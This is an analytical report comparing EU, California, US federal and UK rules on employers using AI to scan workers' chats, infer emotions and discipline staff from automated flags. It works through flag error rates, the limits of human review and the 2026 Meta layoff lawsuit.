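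The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the ban in Article 5(1)(f) only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which the Act defines as data from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. The article itself does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" contains the same condition. Under the guidelines, the ban covers software that infers emotions from how someone types, but not software that infers them from what someone writes. The Commission's example of text analysis outside the ban is software that assesses the tone of an article, not an employee's mood, but the reason given, that text is not biometric data, applies to both.

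The law firm Freshfields notes that facial expressions, posture and movements also count as biometric data, and that the Commission extends the ban to inferring intentions. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions, so the ban does not cover systems that detect drowsy drivers. The ban also protects job applicants and people on probation, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

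The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use emotion recognition to prevent theft or fraud. The medical exception does not allow general monitoring of the workforce for stress or burnout.

People have much less control over their faces or typing rhythm than over their words, which is one argument for the biometric condition. But an employee who complains to a friend in a private chat chose those words for the friend, not for the employer. The preamble's concern about reliability also applies to text, since tests have found software mistaking a dialect for anger. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a worker could still argue that the ban covers text because Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The definition elsewhere in the Act makes that argument difficult, though not hopeless.

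### California's AB 1883

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026. It forbids employers to use workplace surveillance tools that use AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. It also forbids them to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), a surveillance tool is any system that collects or helps to collect employees' data, activities, communications or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. The law applies whether or not a tool uses biometric data, and it makes no exception for employees who consent. It covers public and private employers of any size.

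AB 1883 sets no start date. HR Dive explains that California laws typically take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, so employers must comply from 1 January 2027. *New California Laws Taking Effect In 2027 Target AI, Social Media, ICE* (Maxwell, 2026) lists limits on AI surveillance of workers among the state's new laws for that year.

An exemption covers developing aircraft for national airspace and developing products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract. A defence contractor therefore cannot score the mood of its accounts department just because it does defence work.

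The law also says that it does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". Lawyers at DLA Piper read this as an exception to the emotion ban (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026), but it could mean only that ordinary safety tools, such as cameras, remain lawful. The bill's history favours the lawyers' reading, because earlier versions excluded AI that inferred emotions from the safety clause, and legislators removed that exclusion in July. If the lawyers are right, the exception could be wide, because AB 1883 neither defines safety nor requires the employer to show that the tool is necessary.

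### One morale score under both laws

Suppose a firm with offices in Munich and Sacramento uses a language model to process everyone's Teams chats each week and score each employee's morale from 1 to 10.

On the Commission's reading, the AI Act would not ban the score in Munich, because the model uses only words. The firm would still need a lawful basis and the works council's agreement, and the score would probably be disproportionate. If the firm added typing speed to the model, the AI Act would ban the score. Likewise, the firm may not score the emotion in people's voices in meetings, but it could run the transcript through the model without breaching the ban.

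In Sacramento, the score would be unlawful from January, because chats are communications and the firm would be using AI to infer how individual employees feel. The law does not define "emotional state", so the firm might argue that morale is an attitude to work instead. That argument would be weak for a score based on frustration and enthusiasm, but stronger for a tool that only listed the subjects people complained about. Reporting team averages would not help if the model first scored each person, but a summary of pooled messages that assessed nobody individually might be lawful.

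| Use of AI | EU AI Act | California from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring morale from the words of chats | Outside the ban, on the Commission's reading | Banned |
| Scoring morale from typing rhythm | Banned | Banned |
| Scoring staff's emotions from their voices on customer calls | Banned | Banned |
| Scoring anger in chats to prevent violence | Outside the ban, on the Commission's reading | Allowed if the safety clause is an exception |
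| Detecting fatigue in drivers | Outside the ban, because fatigue is not an emotion | Probably allowed as a safety measure |

Some tools will remain hard to classify. Burger King's headset assistant, "Patty", can identify when employees use phrases associated with friendliness, according to HR Dive. Counting how often someone says "thank you" would only record behaviour, but reporting that an employee sounds unfriendly would be much closer to inferring an emotional state.

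The California ban fits workplace chats better than the EU ban, which protects only workers' faces, voices and typing. That does little for an employee who doesn't want the employer to learn from their chats that they are unhappy. But the EU's safety exception is much narrower, and European workers can also rely on the GDPR.

### What legislators removed from AB 1883

The final law is much narrower than the bill that reached the California Senate. In March, the bill restricted whole types of tool, including those with facial, gait or emotion recognition. In April its author, Isaac Bryan, changed it to target particular uses. The version that passed the Assembly in May would have banned employers from using a surveillance tool to infer a protected status, such as religion or disability, or information about workers engaging in legally protected activity.

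Legislators then removed most of these provisions, as the marked-up versions in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show. The dates come from LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026).

| Amendment | What the bill lost |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The bans on inferring protected activity, protected status or anything from gait, the limits on facial recognition, and the restriction on the safety clause |
| 13 August | Coverage of independent contractors, and workers' own right to sue |
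| 21 August | The ban on AI merely "capable of" inferring emotions, which became a ban on using it for that purpose |

The last change was probably sensible. Almost any language model can infer emotions from text, so the earlier wording might have banned every scanner built on one, including those that only looked for leaked passwords. But the change also made the law harder to enforce, because it is easier to establish what a tool can do than what an employer used it for. German courts avoid this difficulty by asking only whether a device can monitor staff, but if it can, they require negotiation rather than a ban.

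Losing the ban on inferring protected activity hurt workers more. The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of the bill's May version, gives the author's examples of what the ban would have covered. Whole Foods used heat maps to track which stores were at high risk of unionising, and Google had a system that alerted managers to internal meetings scheduled with 100 or more employees. Perceptyx, which analyses employee surveys and digital focus groups, said it could create a "union vulnerability index".

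Business groups objected that a security camera cannot turn itself off during a strike, and that employers already store and scan company email for security, including emails about protected activity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) records these objections and replies that the April amendments let employers keep using surveillance technology and banned only narrow uses of it. This reply is persuasive for email, since employers can store a message about a union or check it for viruses without inferring who supports the union. A clearer definition of "infer" could have resolved the objection about cameras.

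A second law signed the same day, Senate Bill 947, restores part of what AB 1883 lost. From 1 July 2027, it will forbid employers to use an automated decision system to infer an employee's protected status, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). It will also forbid using one to "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights. An earlier version said "predict or take adverse action", according to a California Legislature analysis. Because the law now says "and", a firm that ranks its stores by their risk of unionising and sends consultants to the riskiest could argue that it has taken no action against any worker. SB 947 covers only systems that help make decisions with a material effect on people, and a union can waive its protections in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

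### Private conversations on digital platforms

The EU has gone further for people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and drivers. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban also covers non-biometric data, so a morale score based on a courier's messages would be unlawful.

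The same article bars these systems from processing personal data about private conversations, including those with other platform workers and their representatives. Platforms also may not process data to predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or bargaining collectively. Scoring couriers on how likely they are to unionize would therefore be unlawful even if the platform never acted on the scores. Platforms also may not infer workers' health, religion, migration status or union membership, or collect data about workers who are neither working nor offering to work. These protections cover self-employed workers as well as employees.

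A ban on processing private conversations is harder to apply than a ban on an inference, because software may have to process a message to find out whether it is private. For example, a courier might use the same app to tell a customer that the food is late and to message another courier about pay. A platform can avoid this problem by separating the channels. Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private and secure way to communicate with each other, and forbids platforms from accessing or monitoring those communications. Ordinary employers could do the same by creating channels that their scanner never covers.

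The Commission must check the laws that governments notify to it before anyone can say with confidence how many member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, because a government can notify an incomplete law. The deadline matters to workers because a directive does not normally bind private companies directly. A courier in a state that is late generally cannot sue a private platform for breaching Article 7, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

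Office workers have no equivalent protection. Employers outside the platform economy can still process private chats if they comply with the GDPR, unless the Commission acts on the European Parliament's request for similar bans.

### Organising and complaining in the United States

American law protects workers' conversations based on what the workers are doing together, not on whether the conversations are private. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who organise or act together, whether or not they have a union, but it excludes supervisors, independent contractors, farm workers and public employees. An employee's message saying "They cut the bonus again, let's all go to the boss on Monday" is very probably protected activity.

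An employer may not punish or threaten employees over protected activity. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, also treats it as unlawful to spy on union activity or to give employees the impression that they are being spied on. But an employer may observe what employees do openly, as long as it does nothing out of the ordinary. In 2019 the Board held that employees generally have no right to use the employer's email system to organise, though an employer may not single out union messages for a ban.

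These rules were developed for managers who photographed pickets or sat outside union meetings, and they fit automated monitoring badly. An employer that has long scanned all chats for leaks and comes across a discussion of pay has probably done nothing out of the ordinary. If it adds "union" to its search terms after hearing about an organising campaign, it has probably broken the law. A language model that sorts every message by topic falls between these two cases, because it might identify organisers even though nobody set it up to do so.

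In October 2022 the Board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a stricter test in a memo on electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Under her test, an employer would presumptively break the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. The employer could respond that its business need outweighed the harm to employees' rights. Even if that argument succeeded, Abruzzo wanted the Board to make the employer disclose what technology it used, why it used it and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances justified secrecy.

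The memo addressed the chilling effect much more directly than the older rules, because it did not require proof that an employer was looking for union activity. But it would have had the Board weigh competing interests in an area where some conduct is forbidden outright, and the Board never adopted it. The acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or the Board's earlier decisions, so targeted surveillance of organisers remains unlawful. The withdrawal still matters because employees cannot sue their employer directly under the Act. Instead, they file a charge, and the general counsel's office decides whether to take it to the Board. A general counsel who does not accept Abruzzo's theory is unlikely to bring the cases that would test it.

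### When software infers sensitive facts

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of sensitive data, such as facts about health, religion, political opinions or union membership, which restricts some inferences for every European employer. Explicit consent can lift the ban, but workers can rarely give it.

A message can fall under Article 9 even if it doesn't state the sensitive fact. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else. In its 2023 Meta case, the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. If an employer's software labels an employee as a union member,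 the employer therefore cannot defend it by showing that the label was wrong.

Article 9 of the GDPR does not list emotions, so a low morale score is not automatically sensitive data. A label such as "possible depression" would be, because it concerns health, and the same result labeled "burnout risk" would probably still count as health data. Article 9 also covers union membership but does not mention interest in joining a union. The Platform Work Directive covers that interest more clearly, because it bans predicting whether workers will exercise their rights.

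The court's broad approach creates a practical problem for employers because any large archive of chats mentions people's illnesses and beliefs. On a strict reading, even a search for leaked passwords processes sensitive data. A more workable rule would distinguish software that deliberately infers sensitive facts from software that merely scans messages containing them, but the court's judgments do not clearly allow this. An employer can reduce the risk by not storing sensitive inferences and by preventing managers from searching for them.

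### Confidential reports and the people who make them

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires most organisations with at least 50 workers to set up an internal channel for reporting breaches of certain EU laws. The channel must keep the reporter's identity confidential and block access by unauthorised staff. The same protection covers any information that could directly or indirectly reveal who the reporter is. Disclosure beyond authorised staff needs the reporter's explicit consent, unless EU or national law requires it for an investigation or court proceedings.

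An employer can breach this duty without reading a report. In 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined a hospital in Perugia €40,000 in a case where network equipment recorded who had connected to the hospital's whistleblowing application. A scanner that copies all outgoing email creates the same risk, because its log shows who wrote to the reporting address and when. Employers should therefore exclude the reporting channel by its address, because by the time a classifier recognises a message as a report, the software has already copied it.

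An employer could also use a language model to compare an anonymous report with years of staff chats and suggest who wrote it. In the EU, trying to identify the author this way would very probably breach the duty of confidentiality. The model might also name the wrong person, who could then suffer for a report that someone else made.

In the United States, legal protection for a worker's report depends on its subject. Audit committees of listed companies must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also forbids hindering reports of possible securities violations to the agency, for example by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. Neither rule expressly requires employers to exclude these communications from monitoring.

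California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most computationally demanding AI models. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not prevent them from reporting, or retaliate if they do, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

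Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process. They must update the reporter each month on the investigation and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. The protection does not cover engineers whose jobs don't involve safety incidents, so they must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The Act provides for anonymity but does not specify how a company must separate the reporting process from its other monitoring. AI developers have good reason to monitor for leaks of model weights and trade secrets, but the software they use may also record an employee opening the reporting form or asking an AI assistant to help draft the report. A developer could protect employees who report much better by hosting the form outside its own network, letting staff use it from personal devices, and forbidding its security team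 to search other records to identify the author.

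## From an automated flag to discipline

A firm's 8,000 employees send 400,000 messages a day, and the firm installs a scanner to find serious violations such as threats and leaks of client data. One message in 100,000 is a real violation, or four a day. The scanner catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. On an average day it therefore flags 3.8 real violations and about 4,000 innocent messages, so only about one flag in a thousand identifies a real violation.

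A buyer could easily miss this, because a scanner that catches 95% of violations and clears 99% of innocent messages sounds accurate. But the share of flags that are right also depends on how common violations are. If p is the share of messages that are violations, d the share of violations the scanner catches and f the share of innocent messages it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

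When violations are this rare, lowering the false-flag rate f helps far more than raising the detection rate d. A scanner that caught every violation would add only one correct flag every five days.

| Innocent messages wrongly flagged | False flags a day | Real violations flagged a day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 3.8 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 3.8 | About 1 in 106 |
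| 0.01% | 40 | 3.8 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 4 | 3.8 | About half |

The table makes the scanner look better than it is, because an employer usually reduces false flags by raising the threshold for a match, which also causes the scanner to miss more violations.

The firm could instead search where violations are more common. Suppose an employee complains of harassment by a colleague, and 20 of the 2,000 messages between them are harassing. The original scanner would flag 19 of those and about 20 innocent ones, so about half of its flags would be right, compared with one in a thousand across the whole firm. German law requires concrete suspicion before the most intrusive monitoring, and this example shows that the requirement also makes the results more reliable.

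Repeated flags are weaker evidence than they seem. In Microsoft's linked products, five potentially risky messages within 24 hours are enough to bring someone under closer surveillance. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the average employee receives a false flag every two days. If these errors fell at random, about seven employees a week would get five or more in a single day. In practice, errors also cluster, because software that misreads one person's dialect or jokes will probably misread them again.

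An employer that disciplined people on flags alone would punish them for about a thousand innocent messages for every real violation, so somebody has to read the flagged messages first. At two minutes each, 4,000 flags a day would take 133 hours to review, which is full-time work for about 17 people. Employers therefore have an incentive to make the review as quick as possible, and how much review is enough has become a legal question.

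### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly has such effects, and a formal warning may too. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

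Article 22 still applies when a manager merely clicks "approve" on an automated decision. European regulators advise that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

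The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say a person had decided, leaving the applicant unprotected.

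The same reasoning could apply to a monitoring vendor that gives each worker a risk score. If a human resources team disciplines nearly everyone who scores above 80, the score is probably the decision, even if a person signs the disciplinary letter. If the team confirms only four of 4,000 flags, it does not draw strongly on any one flag. The proportion of flags that reviewers reject is therefore useful evidence of whether their review is real, although a high rejection rate may only mean that the software is bad.

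It is somewhat uncertain how SCHUFA applies to workplaces. The case involved two separate organisations, whereas an employer that runs its own scanner controls both the score and the decision. A court can therefore examine the whole process without treating the score as a separate decision. It is also unclear whether closer surveillance, which may follow a flag automatically, affects a worker significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

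The Platform Work Directive has a simpler rule for couriers and other platform workers. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

### What the worker can find out

A worker who wants to contest a flag needs to know what produced it. In C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data.

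The person must be able to understand the explanation. Handing over a complex formula does not meet the court's test, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might. A worker with a high risk score could then learn that three messages about a bonus had raised it and that it would have been normal without them. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

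Employers who use language models will find this hard, because a model can give a fluent explanation of its output that may not describe what led to it. An employer could rerun the model with some of the messages removed and compare the results, which would come closer to what the court asked for.

Workers have a right to this explanation only for automated decisions that Article 22 covers. An employer that adds a meaningful human reviewer avoids both the ban and the duty to explain the software's logic, though the worker can still request a copy of their data. A worker may therefore learn less about the software when someone carefully reviews the decision than when no one does.

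### Britain's looser regime

The UK replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means on most lawful bases. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. UK workers therefore usually have to object after the decision, whereas EU employers need an exception before they can use the software this way.

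The old restrictions largely survive for decisions based on sensitive data, which any large set of chats is likely to contain. The new regime also forbids significant decisions that are solely automated and rely on the Act's relaxed version of legitimate interest. An employer that skips the balancing test because it is scanning chats to detect crime cannot then dismiss people automatically.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and European regulators already interpreted the GDPR in much the same way. British employees who qualify can also claim unfair dismissal. A tribunal will ask whether the employer carried out a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the employee committed misconduct. An employer that relied on a flag nobody had looked into would be unlikely to meet that standard.

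### The AI Act's duties for employment systems

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is intended to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on personal traits or behaviour, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A scanner that scores employees' conduct very probably qualifies. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, so a vendor could not avoid this classification by describing its risk scores as preparation for a human decision.

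Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. It must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. A buyer should look for the false-flag rate in those instructions, because a single accuracy figure is almost useless when violations are rare. If one message in 100,000 is a violation, software that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate.

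The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override that output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also follow the instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. Besides telling staff before it introduces the system, the employer must inform the people the system helps it make decisions about.

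The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the decision. That would partly close a gap in the GDPR, under which people lose the right to an account of the software's logic when a human reviewer is involved.

These duties were to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. High-risk systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer that installs a scanner in 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years, though frequent updates to the underlying language model could count as such a change.

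### What California's SB 947 requires

California's legislature first passed a bill on automated discipline in 2025, but the governor vetoed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). Its successor, SB 947, applies from 1 July 2027. In the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office of the bill's author called it the first such law in the United States.

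The text published by GovBuddy covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation, helps or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. That would include a flag that leads to discipline, while spam filters, firewalls and databases are outside the definition. Employers' duties then depend on how heavily they rely on the software:

| Role of the software in discipline or dismissal | What the employer must do |
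|---|---|
| The employer relies on it solely | It may not make the decision this way |
| The employer relies on it primarily | A human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must notify the worker |
| The employer relies on it less than primarily | Neither duty applies |

The reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the software's output or with other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or the employer cannot corroborate it, the employer must not use the output for the decision.

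Having a reviewer recheck the same data works better for some tools than for others. If the software flags "I'll burn this place down" as a threat, the reviewer can read the whole conversation and see that it is a joke about a bonus. But if the software rates someone's productivity from keystrokes, the keystroke log will confirm the rating even when the employee spent the day on the phone, so the reviewer can test the rating only with other evidence.

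The employer must give the worker the notice along with the decision, as a separate document in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the output, and it must give a contact for questions. The worker can ask for a meaningful description of their own data that the software used. The law does not require the employer to state the software's error rate.

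SB 947 does not define "primarily", so an employer can avoid the corroboration and notice requirements by claiming that the software was only one factor. The law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof once the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor shows that the employer used such software to make the decision. The employer must then prove that it did not primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. Workers cannot sue under the law themselves, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. The corroboration rule does not cover a denied promotion, a worse shift or closer surveillance.

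### The 26 Meta workers

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the employees selected for layoffs sued the company anonymously in federal court in California. A Reuters report by Wiessner describes the case as apparently the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI to conduct layoffs.

The plaintiffs allege that Meta scored and ranked staff with several internal systems. According to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026), these included an assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own communications and documents, and counts of how much each person used AI. Another alleged system derived productivity scores from keystrokes, screen content, browser history, messages and emails. *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems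 targeted workers* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the complaint traces this data to a monitoring programme that began earlier in 2026. The alleged programme resembles Meta's Model Capability Initiative, which Meta said it would not use to assess performance.

All 26 plaintiffs had taken, requested or received approval for protected leave within the previous two years. They say that Meta's systems kept running while people were away, so someone on maternity or medical leave appeared unproductive. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, report that eight of the plaintiffs had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four were men who had taken parental leave. The plaintiffs argue that the layoff selection method fell more heavily on women, who take more such leave. This is a disparate impact claim. In such a claim, a neutral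 practice can be discriminatory if it disproportionately burdens a protected group and is not necessary for the job. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to give these claims low priority, but workers can still bring them.

Meta denies the allegations. It told Ortutay and Olson that the decisions "were and are made by people, not AI." Linh Doan, a human resources director, stated in a sworn declaration that business leaders had selected people by criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location and skills, and that leave and disability had played no part. According to Wiessner's later analysis of the case, Meta also denied in its filings that it had based layoffs or performance reviews on how much people used AI.

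A person can make the final choice and still rely on a software-generated score, as the bank did in SCHUFA. Meta's listed criteria include past performance ratings, so the important factual question is what went into those ratings. The plaintiffs have not been able to show this. On 17 July Judge William Orrick observed that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened" and refused to halt the layoffs.

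Orrick found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits", but he held that arbitrators could later compensate the plaintiffs for most of their losses, including lost health insurance and shares. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he ordered Meta to explain how and why it selected those four.

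The plaintiffs had signed arbitration agreements, so they could ask the court only to preserve their jobs during arbitration. Meta argued in August that they could seek the same relief in the individual arbitrations they had already filed, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At a hearing on 24 August, the latest reported step in the case, Orrick indicated that they would probably not get a longer-lasting injunction. According to Miller's *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (2026), the record did not persuade him that they were likely to win, and he suggested they seek an independent audit of the layoffs in arbitration.

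October news coverage of a Meta suit refers to this same case. Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) describes the 26 employees and the July ruling as background to an interview about how listening to employees differs from monitoring them. It reports no new claim or decision.

Arbitrators will therefore decide the merits in separate, confidential hearings. Even if one arbitrator finds that Meta's software penalised people for taking leave, the other plaintiffs may never see the evidence. SB 947 might have helped if it had been in force, since a layoff is arguably a termination decision. Even then, Meta would not have had to prove anything until the state showed that the company had used such software to make the decision.

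### Whether human review works

Experiments have found that people often follow software when it is wrong, although laws on automated decisions assume they will notice the error. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated flight task. The instruments were always right, and some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed that the prompt was wrong.

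Experts also defer to automated suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

An experiment closer to human resources work had a more reassuring result. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands, including 1,345 civil servants, to choose a teacher whose contract a school should not renew. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more often than the same prediction from a human expert. People may therefore defer to software only as much as they defer to advice in general. But the comparison does not show that they would catch a wrong prediction from either source.

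Reviewers of rare violations may make the opposite mistake and dismiss everything. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for tools among other objects. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the firm with 4,000 false flags a day, only about one flag in a thousand is right. Reading chats differs from searching images, but a reviewer who has closed 900 harmless messages in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one. A 2006 review found that doctors also overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety warnings.

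Dismissing too many flags protects innocent workers but defeats the purpose of the scanner. Deference to the software is more dangerous when it produces a few confident scores, as it might in a layoff. But even a little deference does great harm when false flags are common. If reviewers upheld 1% of the 4,000 false flags, they would uphold 40 cases a day against innocent people and at most four against guilty ones. For nine in ten upheld cases to be right, they could uphold only about one false flag in 10,000, even if they caught every real violation the scanner found. An employer cannot rely on review to correct for a scanner that makes this many errors.

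Britain's Post Office scandal shows that several layers of human review can fail for years. From 1999, the Post Office pursued branch operators over shortfalls recorded by its Horizon accounting software. Many of those shortfalls did not exist. Investigators, prosecutors and judges all considered the cases, and courts convicted more than 900 people. The accused could rarely get the technical records that might have cleared them, a difficulty the Meta plaintiffs also face.

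Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argues that such policies can make matters worse by making flawed software look legitimate. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. An employer could gather similar evidence by adding messages with known correct answers to the reviewers' queue and counting the reviewers' mistakes.

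The design of the review also matters. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think before seeing it, for example by making their own decision first, though they liked these designs less. Microsoft's product does nearly the opposite. It highlights the words that triggered the flag and lets the reviewer see earlier warnings given to the sender. A reviewer who first read the whole conversation without the label would be more likely to recognise a joke.

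The sender can often explain a message better than anyone else. Workers have a right to give their side when the GDPR permits a solely automated decision on the basis of contract or consent, and in Britain that right applies to solely automated decisions more generally. SB 947 lists witness interviews among the evidence an employer may use, but does not require the employer to ask the employee what the message meant.

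## How the limits are enforced

An employer that monitors messages unlawfully risks a regulator's fine, a claim for damages, a court order to stop, and the exclusion of evidence it wanted to use in a dismissal case. European regulators can impose large fines, but most of their fines for workplace monitoring have been small. German and French courts often admit evidence that an employer gathered unlawfully. All of these remedies depend on someone discovering the breach.

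| Route | Who starts it | What the employer may lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine under the GDPR | A regulator, often after a complaint | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Regulators rarely come near the maximum |
| Damages | The worker | From €200 to €15,000 in recent German cases | The worker must prove harm |
| Injunction | The works council | Use of the system | Past discipline usually stands |
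| Exclusion of evidence | A worker contesting a dismissal | The dismissal case | Courts seldom exclude proof of deliberate misconduct |

### How workers find out

Staff at an H&M service centre in Nuremberg learned in October 2019 that managers had been keeping notes on their illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, after a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for a few hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) says that many workers know their employer monitors them but not how much, or what it does with the information.

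A European worker who suspects monitoring can make an access request. The employer must normally reply within a month, free of charge, with a copy of the worker's data and an explanation of why it is processed and who receives it. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can also learn when and why someone consulted their data, though usually not which employee did so. A worker could therefore find out that someone opened their chats the day before a disciplinary meeting.

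The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that the right of access is one of the few GDPR rights that are well enforced at work. It is especially useful where the worker has to prove the case and the employer has no general duty to hand over documents. The first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee had obtained evidence through an access request. *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers used such requests to ask how the company's software assigned rides, set prices and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to disclose some of this information.

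Employers complain that people use access requests as a weapon. In March 2026 the Court of Justice partly agreed, in a case about a man who subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and requested his data thirteen days later. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*, a company may refuse a request whose sole purpose is to obtain compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. Goodwin's *Weaponising Access Rights* (2026) notes that even a person's first request can be refused on this ground. A dismissed worker seeking evidence is in a stronger position, because the court held in 2023 that a patient could request medical records in order to sue a dentist.

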